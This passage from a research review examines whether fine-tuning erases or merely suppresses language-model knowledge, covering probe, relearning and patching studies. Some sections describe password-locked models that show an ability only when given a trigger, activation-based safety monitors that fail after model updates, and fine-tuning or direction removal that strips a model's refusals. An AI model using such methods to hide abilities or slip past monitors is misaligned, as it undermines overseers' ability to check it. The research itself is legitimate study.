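Each term σₖuₖvₖᵀ is one direction of change, and the coefficient αₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. Only these coefficients were trained. For the second robot model, accuracy on the picture questions rose from 8.2% to 48.7%, while success on three sets of robot tasks stayed between 88% and 93%. A plain average of the original weights and those of the first robot model reached 21.7% on the questions and failed every robot task.

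The merged model shows that one network can hold both abilities, and that robot control doesn't require most of the damage to language. It isn't evidence that the robot model still contained the lost knowledge, because the method puts back the original weights. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It trains robot models on one task after another, then swaps parts between models from different stages. Restoring either the old vision-language part or the old action head brought back some of the performance on the earlier task, but not all, so changes in both parts contributed to the loss. The study also retrains the later vision-language part on the earlier task and measures how fast it learns. As in any relearning test, fast learning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if a model that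 never learned the task learns it more slowly.

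## Controlled experiments in which the original knowledge is known exactly

Nobody can list everything that a model trained on web text knew before fine-tuning. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a set of rules or facts, generating all the training data from it, and training a small transformer from scratch. They then know what the model has learned and can train control models that never learned it. They can also measure separately whether information is present in the hidden states and whether the model uses it.

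Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built such a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The model's training data contain only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities, but a linear probe can recover the map of coordinates from its hidden states. In a model trained on questions about angles, the map was essentially fixed after 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising. Even before any fine-tuning, then, a model can contain information that it does not yet fully use.

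Park also fine-tuned a model on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Fine-tuning on distance questions let the model use the new cities only for distances, whereas fine-tuning on angle questions improved its performance on the new cities in every task. A model's failure to use a fact in one task is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place beneath a thin layer of new behaviour, which they call a wrapper. In their main experiment, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to answer questions about strings of letters, such as how often a, b or c occurs in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some runs they planted a shortcut by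 giving every fine-tuning string exactly one more b than a, so that the model could count a and add one.

The table gives accuracy after 10,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Every model had counted a almost perfectly beforehand.

| Share of pretraining questions about b | Shortcut in fine-tuning | Counts a | Counts b, shortcut absent from test | Counts b, shortcut present in test |
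|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| 0.1% | Always | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | Never | 97.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 30% | Always | 41.2% | 19.6% | 100% |

When b was rare in pretraining and the shortcut was always present in fine-tuning, the model answered questions about b correctly whenever the shortcut held and never otherwise. Counting a and adding one would produce this pattern, so the model could probably still count a, even though it answered only 17.5% of the questions about a correctly.

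Linear probes supported this reading. In most settings they recovered the count of a from the fine-tuned model's hidden states about as accurately at each layer as from the pretrained model's. Pruning gave stronger evidence, because a probe can learn a task from its labels, while deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to create an ability to count. Jain and colleagues deleted the neurons whose removal they expected to most reduce the error on counting a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate with the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a, and the new skill declined as it returned.

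They also ran a relearning test called reverse fine-tuning. The control was a model that had learned to count *b* but not *a*. Models that had often seen *b* in pretraining data counted *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely seen *b* needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the control, which learned to count *a* only at the higher learning rate. The old ability therefore sped up relearning in both cases, but when *b* had been rare in pretraining, it reduced the number of steps by only a third. The 3,000 steps still needed are far more than the "few gradient steps" in the paper's summary.

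The suppression can also depend on the prompt. In one variant, the prompt could use any of several symbols to request the same counting task, and fine-tuning used only one of them. The fine-tuned model failed to count a when the prompt contained that symbol but counted a perfectly with the others, provided pretraining had included b often enough. Developers create this dependence deliberately in password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

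### Suppressing plot twists

To test the account on ordinary English, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters on children's stories labelled with features such as a twist or a bad ending. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method removed stories with twists from the data. A harsher one also attached the instruction to write a twist to stories that had none. Afterwards they retrained each model on stories with twists, along with a control model pretrained without any. They used a classifier with 92% accuracy to count how many of the generated stories had a twist.

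| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twist stories removed, misleading instructions added | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never-learned control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The harsher method gives the clearest comparison because its model and the control start from the same rate. After 30 steps, the model that could once write twists was well ahead, so some of the ability had survived. But the rates are noisy, and the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The difference was clearer in the prediction error on twist stories, which in the fine-tuned models fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Linear probes for twists also lost little accuracy compared with the gap between the pretrained model and the control.

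### When the ability did change

Most limits of the wrapper account involve the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In the counting models, probes for the letter a were less accurate when the learning rate was higher and pretraining had rarely included b. Jain and colleagues also studied transformers whose weights they had compiled directly from a short program, so they knew the mechanism as well as the task. After fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, a compiled model that had counted the letter a still attended to it, and retraining at a very low rate revived the old attention pattern. After fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining did not revive it. In a second compiled model, which found the fifth-largest letter in a string, only the lowest rate they tried left the sorting step intact.

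Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning at learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. They also count a capability as present if a linear readout at any layer gives the right answer, even if no later layer uses that information, which makes survival easier to establish. The number of a's is a property of the input, so these experiments don't show what happens to stored facts.

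### Facts about invented people

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

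To test whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The model cannot learn Curtis Emley's birthday from questions about other people, so this retraining could restore the habit of answering but not the missing facts. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training, so nearly all the facts had survived in the weights. The recovery test was also scored more strictly, since it required the whole answer to match, while the original drop was measured on the first token.

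The design is stronger than most relearning tests because it doesn't depend on comparing relearning speeds. A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues is weaker because it lacked a control model that had never learned to refuse. Fine-tuning on ten examples cut the rate at which Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. It is unclear how much of this rise was recovery, since a capable model might learn to refuse from ten examples anyway.

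The four points missing at the end of the biography experiment could be the start of a real loss. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues trained long enough to show whether suppressed knowledge eventually disappears.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned language models for up to ten times as many steps as they had pretrained them. Their training data came from an artificial grammar with hidden levels. Each sequence starts from one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and so on for four levels, which produces 16 visible tokens. Every symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so a reader who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the whole hidden tree.

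With 24 symbols, this grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences. For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol at every level, which leaves about 344 million. The fine-tuning data contain nothing new and nothing that explicitly penalises the deleted expansions, which simply never occur. The model, a transformer with 12.6 million parameters, learned by predicting the next token in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

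Luo and colleagues followed the deleted rules in three ways:

- **Generation.** They let the model write sequences, worked out the hidden tree of each one, and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate is one half before fine-tuning.
- **Representation.** They took a sequence x that used only kept rules and replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym to make x′. They then compared the standardised hidden states, each a list of d numbers, by averaging q = h(x) · h(x′) / d. A value near 1 means that the model still treats the two expansions as equivalent. For comparison, they also replaced the symbol with a different one.
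- **Use in context.** They measured how well the model predicted a last token that followed the kept rules when the text before it contained deleted ones.

Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the hidden symbol, using only kept rules, and then tested them on deleted ones. Unlike an ordinary refitted probe, such a probe can succeed only if the model still represents a deleted expansion the same way as its kept synonyms.

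The model quickly stopped generating deleted rules at every level, but its representations of them stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps, with q close to 1. During this interval, when the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model usually identified the hidden symbol correctly and completed the sequence with kept rules. Much later, q fell, predictions after deleted rules got worse, and many completions no longer fitted the first half. These failures occurred almost only when the first half contained deleted rules, so the model had lost the ability to recognize those rules rather than the grammar as a whole.

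### Why suppression is fast

Suppression was not equally fast at every level. Rules at the bottom of the tree disappeared first and rules at the top last. If each symbol keeps k of its m expansions, the curves for the different levels ℓ line up when time is measured in units of

k^(ℓ/2)

With k = 3, the rules at level 4 take about five times as long to disappear as those at level 1.

Luo and colleagues trace this to the strength of the training signal. In a simplified model with fixed features, the first update is proportional to the change in the next-token probabilities. At the bottom level, a token originally has about six possible successors with a probability of 1/6 each. Deleting three of them raises the others to 1/3, so every probability changes by 1/6. A deletion higher up affects the next token through many different paths, whose effects largely average out. The typical squared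 change, with v symbols, is

δ² ≈ (1/v) · (1/k^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)

For k = 3 and m = 6, this makes the signal at level 4 about 3.8 times weaker than at level 1. The ratio approaches 5.2, the value that fits the curves, only when the kept rules are a small fraction of the original ones. More seriously, when Luo and colleagues trained a version of the network with its features held fixed, that version matched the real network's timing only at the bottom level and was too slow at higher levels. It is still not known why the rule works at those levels.

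### Noise as the cause of the slow loss

Once the output has adapted, the weights keep moving, because each batch of training data gives a slightly different gradient. Luo and colleagues proposed that this noise gradually erodes representations that the new data no longer require. Their main test varied the learning rate η. They trained with Adam, a common algorithm that rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates all push in one direction, a weight has moved by ηt after t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance r is therefore

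steady push: t = r/η

random noise: t = (r/η)²

At a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady push covers a distance of 0.01 in 100 steps, while noise takes 10,000. At 0.0003, the push takes about 33 steps and noise about 1,100. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes movement from the push three times faster and movement from noise nine times faster.

As predicted, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time to the loss of representations scaled as 1/η² across three learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. The distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew roughly as √t late in training.

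The slow loss could still have occurred because training kept suppressing the deleted rules. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token once its score was far below the leading token's (a probability ratio of about 1 to 3,000). Training then stopped suppressing the deleted rules any further, but their representations decayed on the same schedule.

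The two scaling laws help explain why Jain and colleagues found wrappers mainly at low learning rates. When the rate is ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and the loss of representations takes a hundred times as many, so the knowledge stays present but hidden for much longer. This explanation is only rough, because they kept the number of steps fixed, so a lower rate also meant less change overall.

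### Weight decay and the pull towards the original weights

If drift causes the loss, holding the weights near their starting point should prevent it. Luo and colleagues added a pull of strength λ towards the pretrained weights θ₀ at every step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

With a strong enough pull, the drift levelled off and probe accuracy for the deleted rules stayed close to 100% throughout the run. A weak pull only delayed the drop in accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty on weight changes had also reduced forgetting in image models.

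Weight decay, a standard setting in language-model training, pulls the weights towards zero instead:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

Weight decay moves the model away from its pretrained weights over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate η = 0.0001 and a decay coefficient λ = 0.1. When this was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken to remove the representations, they disappeared correspondingly earlier.

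Neither pull changed how quickly the model stopped generating deleted rules, and the rate at which it generated them stayed low in every run. Two models can therefore produce almost identical output even though only one has kept the suppressed knowledge.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning. When retraining started after the fast suppression but before the slow loss, the model relearned the deleted rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. When it started after the representations were lost, the model learned only the top level faster than a randomly initialized network, and it learned the lower three more slowly.

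Relearning began to slow while the probes were still almost perfect. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining had to reverse this before the model would generate them again. At the bottom level, this made relearning slower than learning from scratch at every stage. Strong suppression can therefore slow relearning too, so slow relearning does not prove erasure. The experiment used one random seed, and its baseline was an untrained network. A baseline trained only on the kept rules would have separated surviving knowledge from general familiarity with the grammar.

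### A bilingual model fine-tuned on English

Luo and colleagues added the missing control in a second experiment, similar to the English-and-French example used earlier to explain relearning tests. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone.

The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it could still process French, the researchers compared its hidden states at the end of a sentence and at the end of the same sentence with its middle words shuffled. The two states become similar if the model no longer registers word order. For French, the similarity rose rapidly only after about 100 steps. This loss of sensitivity to word order is comparable to the one seen in BERT during long fine-tuning.

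The model's use of French changed at about the same time. Before then, a relevant French context improved its predictions as much as an English one did, compared with unrelated sentences in the same language. By the end of fine-tuning, the French context gave almost no benefit, as in a model never trained on French.

In the relearning test, the model resumed training on bilingual text after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps of training on English. After 100 steps of English, it recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 or more, it relearned French almost as slowly as a control pretrained only on English learned it. The control learned French faster than a network with random weights, which would therefore have been too easy a comparison.

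The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which shares much less structure with English. They fine-tuned only once in each direction. They also used only one fine-tuning learning rate, so the experiment confirms the order of events but doesn't test whether noise caused the later loss. Weight decay didn't cause the loss, since runs without it gave similar results.

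### What may not carry over to frontier models

Luo and colleagues looked for the same separation in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 835,000 Python files converted to a single style, with four-space indentation in one experiment and one way of formatting text strings in the other. They then tracked the styles they had removed, such as tab indentation, and report similar timescale separations only "in limited cases". This is weak support because formatting is shallow knowledge and even these models are far smaller than frontier ones.

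The slow loss can matter in practice, even though fine-tuning is usually short compared with pretraining. In the bilingual experiment, the loss of French began soon after the first hundred steps, which amounted to about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining data. Larger models may hold knowledge more redundantly and lose it later, but we can't tell from these experiments how much later.

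Developers of chat models also fine-tune on varied data, which still exercises many old abilities. The noise account applies to representations that training on the new data neither maintains nor systematically changes, so the losses should be concentrated in abilities that the data don't exercise. Luo and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, whereas developers often lower it during training. If noise is the cause, the expected squared drift depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, so a rate that falls linearly to zero would produce a third as much squared drift as one that stays at its starting value.

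Deleting rules is also an unusually simple kind of fine-tuning. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new random ones, the model's predictions first got worse and then improved in stages as it learned the new grammar. In that experiment they measured the model against the new rules, so the results do not show how much of the old ones survived.

Reinforcement learning is the largest gap, because Luo and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Some common RL methods make no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so noise could build up differently. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL kept more of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's original circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but nobody knows exactly what that model had learned.

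*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses RL in a fully known setting, but to study what RL adds. In pretraining, the model learned to apply the rules of a grammar one at a time, both expanding symbols into strings and contracting strings back into symbols. RL then rewarded it for contracting long strings to the right symbol within a limited length. On the hardest problems, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model found solutions within 16 attempts by combining several contractions into one valid step. The same grammar could show what RL removes, because the reward never requires the model to expand a symbol. Testing whether the ability to expand symbols disappears from the model's output before it disappears from the representations would extend the two-timescale result to RL.

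## Comparing base language models with their instruction-tuned and distilled versions

Developers often release both a pretrained base model and an assistant made from it by post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Researchers seldom have a control model that never learned the information being tested, but they can compare these two versions because the assistant's training starts from the base model's weights. They can check whether a probe or direction found in the base model still works in the assistant, and whether the assistant still correctly answers questions that the base model got right.

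### A probe that never saw the successor

In the fixed-probe design, researchers train a linear probe on the base model's hidden states and apply it unchanged to those of the instruction-tuned or distilled version. They then train a second linear probe on that version's hidden states to measure how well a probe fitted to them could do.

Success with a fixed probe is stronger evidence of preservation than success with a refitted one, because a refitted probe may learn from its new labels what the model has lost. A fixed probe, trained only on the base model, can work only if the successor still encodes the property in much the same direction. This is unlikely to happen by chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016.

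Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran this test on four base models with two successors each, the developer's own chat model and a model distilled by DeepSeek. DeepSeek made each distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning because their hidden states were nearly identical to the base models'.

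The probes had to separate harmful from harmless requests in XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and another asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were missing from its training data. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the angle between the two models' safety directions, each of which runs from the model's average state for safe prompts to its average for unsafe ones.

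| Successor | Base probe on base model | Same probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
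| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the fixed probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. These estimates are less certain than they look because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. AUC could still have dropped by a few hundredths in some models.

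Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 such directions from arbitrary labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most rotated about as much as the safety direction. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. The rotation is therefore not evidence that distillation damaged the representation of harm in particular.

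### How a direction can turn while the probe survives

A probe's score is w · h + b, so a change in h affects the score only if it has a component along w. Suppose w = (1, 0), the average safe prompt is at (0, 0), and the average unsafe prompt is at (2, 0). If post-training moves the unsafe average to (2, 1.15), the line between the averages turns by about 30°, but both averages get the same scores as before. A new probe could also use the second coordinate and separate the classes better. In the table, the new probe similarly did better than the fixed one in all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033.

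The fixed probe does lose something if the distance between the averages stays the same and the whole line turns by an angle θ. The distance along w then shrinks by a factor of cos θ, which leaves 87% of it after a turn of 30°. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. Reducing d to 87% of that gives 1.57, and the AUC falls to 0.867. Even a pure rotation of 30° therefore costs only about three hundredths.

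On the distilled models, the fixed probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the successors' own probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on four models and the chat models showed no consistent difference. The formula also assumes that each class forms a round cloud of points, which may not be true of real hidden states.

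The same geometry limits what the design can detect. If distillation had erased everything in the second number of the example, the probe's scores would not have changed, so a probe for harmful requests can still work in a model that has lost its ability to process French.

### Alarming words and shifted scores

A fixed probe can also keep working across both models because it relies on shallow features of the prompt, such as alarming words, that both models preserve. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

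The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a second benchmark that contains toxic requests and benign ones that sound harmful. The classifier scored 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.20 for the largest model but by only 0.03 for Llama. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful as unsafe, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Part of what survived distillation therefore represents how dangerous a request sounds.

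On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts, although their AUC on OR-Bench fell by at most 0.015. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more prompts cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes in 18 comparisons between models and their updated versions. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts before the update. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update, yet the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If the scores are normally distributed and keep their spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce this rise. Such a shift loses no information,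 and choosing a new threshold corrects it. A rise in a fixed probe's false alarms is therefore not enough to show that the representation has broken down.

### Properties that transfer less well

Fixed probes fail much more often for some other properties. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models with variants of LoRA, which trains a small addition to frozen weights. Depending on the variant, 43% to 54% of the fixed probes lost at least 0.05 AUC. When Duan only lowered the precision of the stored weights, fewer than 2% lost that much.

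How often Duan's probes degraded depended heavily on the property being probed. Across all updates, including those that only reduced precision, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 36% for harmful requests from a general dataset and 8% for XSTest. Tsatsos's main result comes from XSTest, where Duan's probes were the most stable. Tsatsos also averaged hidden states over the last eight tokens at a layer chosen for its accuracy, while Duan used the last token at six fixed depths.

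Most of the probes that failed did so because fine-tuning had rearranged the information they read, not because it had removed it. In 42 cases that Duan examined, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The new labels used for refitting could in principle have taught the probes the property, but a second repair used no labels. Duan fitted a linear map from the fine-tuned model's states back to the original model's states for the same prompts, then applied the old probe. For personal information, this brought the AUC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts did not work. The fine-tuned states must therefore still have contained the distinction in a form that a linear map could recover.

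### Answers that chat models decline to give

Chat models refuse some questions that their base models answer. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tests whether those answers are still in the chat models' hidden states. The answers were numbers, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these numbers have no reliable true value, so the experiment tests only whether the model's own estimate is still there, regardless of its accuracy.

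Researchers gave three small chat models a neutral sentence that named only a country, occupation or person, and recorded the hidden states. They then trained linear probes on these states to predict the numbers that the same models produced once the researchers had got past their refusals. The probes' predictions for new cases were often accurate. For a country's average IQ, the correlation was above 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, the correlations in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model were around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. They were significantly lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6.

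In the transfer test, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes only on the base model's states and answers, then applied them to the chat model. These probes predicted many of the chat model's withheld answers about as well as the chat model's own probes did. Transfer was much less reliable for political figures and invented names. The chat model's own probes had often failed on these cases too, so the base model may have had no stable estimate to carry over.

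These correlations are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a country's name evokes many related facts, so a probe could predict the model's IQ estimate from, say, the model's representation of national wealth, even if the model doesn't represent the estimate itself. A probe for wealth would be a useful comparison. Second, correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, just as the AUC ignores shifts, so a fixed probe can rank countries correctly while getting every number wrong.

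Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the models may also partly invent their answers to fit the prompt. The correlations usually rose when the probes used states from the prompts that had produced the answers. For one of the two methods, they rose by more than 0.1 in nearly all cases.

To find out whether the models use these estimates, the researchers had the chat models compare up to 15,000 pairs of countries, occupations or politicians, again after getting past the refusals. They turned the choices into a ranking for each attribute. For two attributes of occupations, the ranking's correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7. We would expect this if the model relied on the estimates, but the researchers did not remove the estimates to see whether the choices changed. They also tested only numbers, so they could not detect whether a model had kept a rough estimate of a quantity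 but lost detailed knowledge of the same subject.

### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

Adding a direction to a model's hidden states and watching its output gives more direct evidence of use. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with several model families. They computed a truthfulness direction as the average state for true statements minus the average state for false ones:

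t = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

Researchers tested whether a base model's direction for separating true from false statements also works in its post-trained versions. They used six sets of simple statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and for each set they computed the direction from the other five. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's direction classified statements in the post-trained versions about as accurately as their own directions did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base direction also changed the post-trained models' "true" and "false" answers about as strongly as adding or subtracting their own. The later layers of these models therefore still respond to a direction that was already present in the base model.

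The refusal direction gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless requests and chose the layer and token position where it most affected refusals. They then removed it from the model's states for harmful requests and added it for harmless ones. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused. The intermediate version had received only supervised fine-tuning.

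| Requests | No intervention | Chat model's own direction | Intermediate version's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base model's direction hardly affects the chat model, but when Du and colleagues added it to the intermediate version, that version refused 85% of harmless requests.

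This result can probably be reconciled with Tsatsos's finding, even though both directions come from comparing harmful with harmless requests, because recognising a harmful request is different from refusing it. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so it had little refusal behaviour to preserve. Post-training probably left the recognition of harm largely in place and added a new refusal mechanism. If so, the failed transfer reflects something the model gained and should not be counted as forgetting.

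Du and colleagues also used patching to examine stored facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding state from a true statement. If the model's answer moves from "false" towards "true", that state carries relevant knowledge. The positions and layers that mattered were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 between Llama's base and chat versions.

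They then patched states from one version into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training apparently added new forms of representation that the base model cannot use, while the old ones still worked. Patching from the base model is like using a fixed probe, with the rest of the post-trained model as the classifier. It shows that the later layers can still use the old form of a fact, but not whether the earlier layers still produce that fact, because the state comes from the base model. The experiment could also miss losses among rarer facts, because the statements covered common knowledge.

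### Counting the questions a model no longer answers

A probe for one property, or an average score on a benchmark, can hide the loss of individual facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Their measure of forgetting, F, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards. They counted changes from incorrect to correct separately.

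On multiple-choice questions, some of the changes come from lucky guesses. If each question has k options, and accuracy is a before training and a′ after it, the share expected by chance is

F_chance = [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] · (1 − a′)

and the corrected measure is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after, but loses 15 and gains 15 others. Its average hasn't changed, yet F is 15%. About 6.7% of the original answers were lucky guesses, and 20% of answers are wrong afterwards, so chance accounts for about 1.3 points. The corrected figure is 13.7%.

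Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sets of questions. They classify forgetting as low below 10%, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above 20%. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge, while many answers to mathematics questions changed from wrong to right. Larger models generally forgot less. Reasoning training that started from base models had a similar pattern, with moderate losses in knowledge and high losses in culture. The models trained this way include distilled DeepSeek-R1 models like those in Tsatsos's study. A model can thus keep its representation of harmful requests and still give wrong answers to many questions it used to get right.

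Harmon and colleagues point out that a model that starts getting a question wrong may still know the answer, because the test can fail to bring it out. Some models trained on code answered general questions and then continued with program code, or put the answer inside the code. Others gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Using a second language model to judge the answers corrected for some of these formatting problems. The prompts also differed, since base models saw several worked examples and tuned models were asked to reason step by step without examples, so the weights don't account for every change in the answers.

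Random sampling is another source of apparent forgetting. The chance correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. But a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time, both before and after training, will be right before training and wrong after it in 21% of comparisons. Running the base model twice would show how many such changes occur without training.

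The count can also understate a loss. A model may still choose the right option after its memory of a fact has weakened, because having the answer among the options makes it easier to retrieve. The count leaves out any fact that post-training erased if the base model had already failed to produce it.

### When a different prompt brings a skill back

A prompt doesn't always make clear which task it calls for, so a model has to infer the task. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) trace forgetting to this inference. Harmon and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that fine-tuning skews the inference without erasing the underlying ability.

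A simple way to express the idea is to split the probability of a correct answer by task:

P(correct) = Σ P(task | prompt) · P(correct | prompt, task)

Suppose a base model treats a prompt as a question with probability 0.8 and as a request for code with probability 0.2. It answers correctly 90% of the time when it treats the prompt as a question and never when it treats it as a request for code, so its accuracy is 72%. If fine-tuning on code reverses the two probabilities, accuracy falls to 18%, even though the model still answers correctly 90% of the time when it treats the prompt as a question. Rewording the prompt to look less like the fine-tuning data could make the model more likely to treat it as a question again.

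Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite the same work for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Such a recovery is good evidence that the ability survived, provided the new prompt doesn't teach it through worked examples. Failure to restore an ability is weaker evidence that it is gone, because researchers can try only a limited number of prompts.

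### Spurious forgetting in larger models

Zheng and colleagues call a loss of performance spurious forgetting when the model still has the knowledge. They describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, which is the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. The relation is closer to a product, since a model that had all the facts but couldn't apply them would answer nothing. In their experiment with invented biographies, retraining on half of the people the model had learned about earlier restored its answers about the other half, which is strong evidence that such losses occur.

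They also saw signs of it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained on eight tasks in a row. Accuracy on some earlier tasks fell sharply, occasionally to zero, then rose again while the model trained on other tasks. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment because the tasks may overlap in content, so later training could have taught the model some of the missing material.

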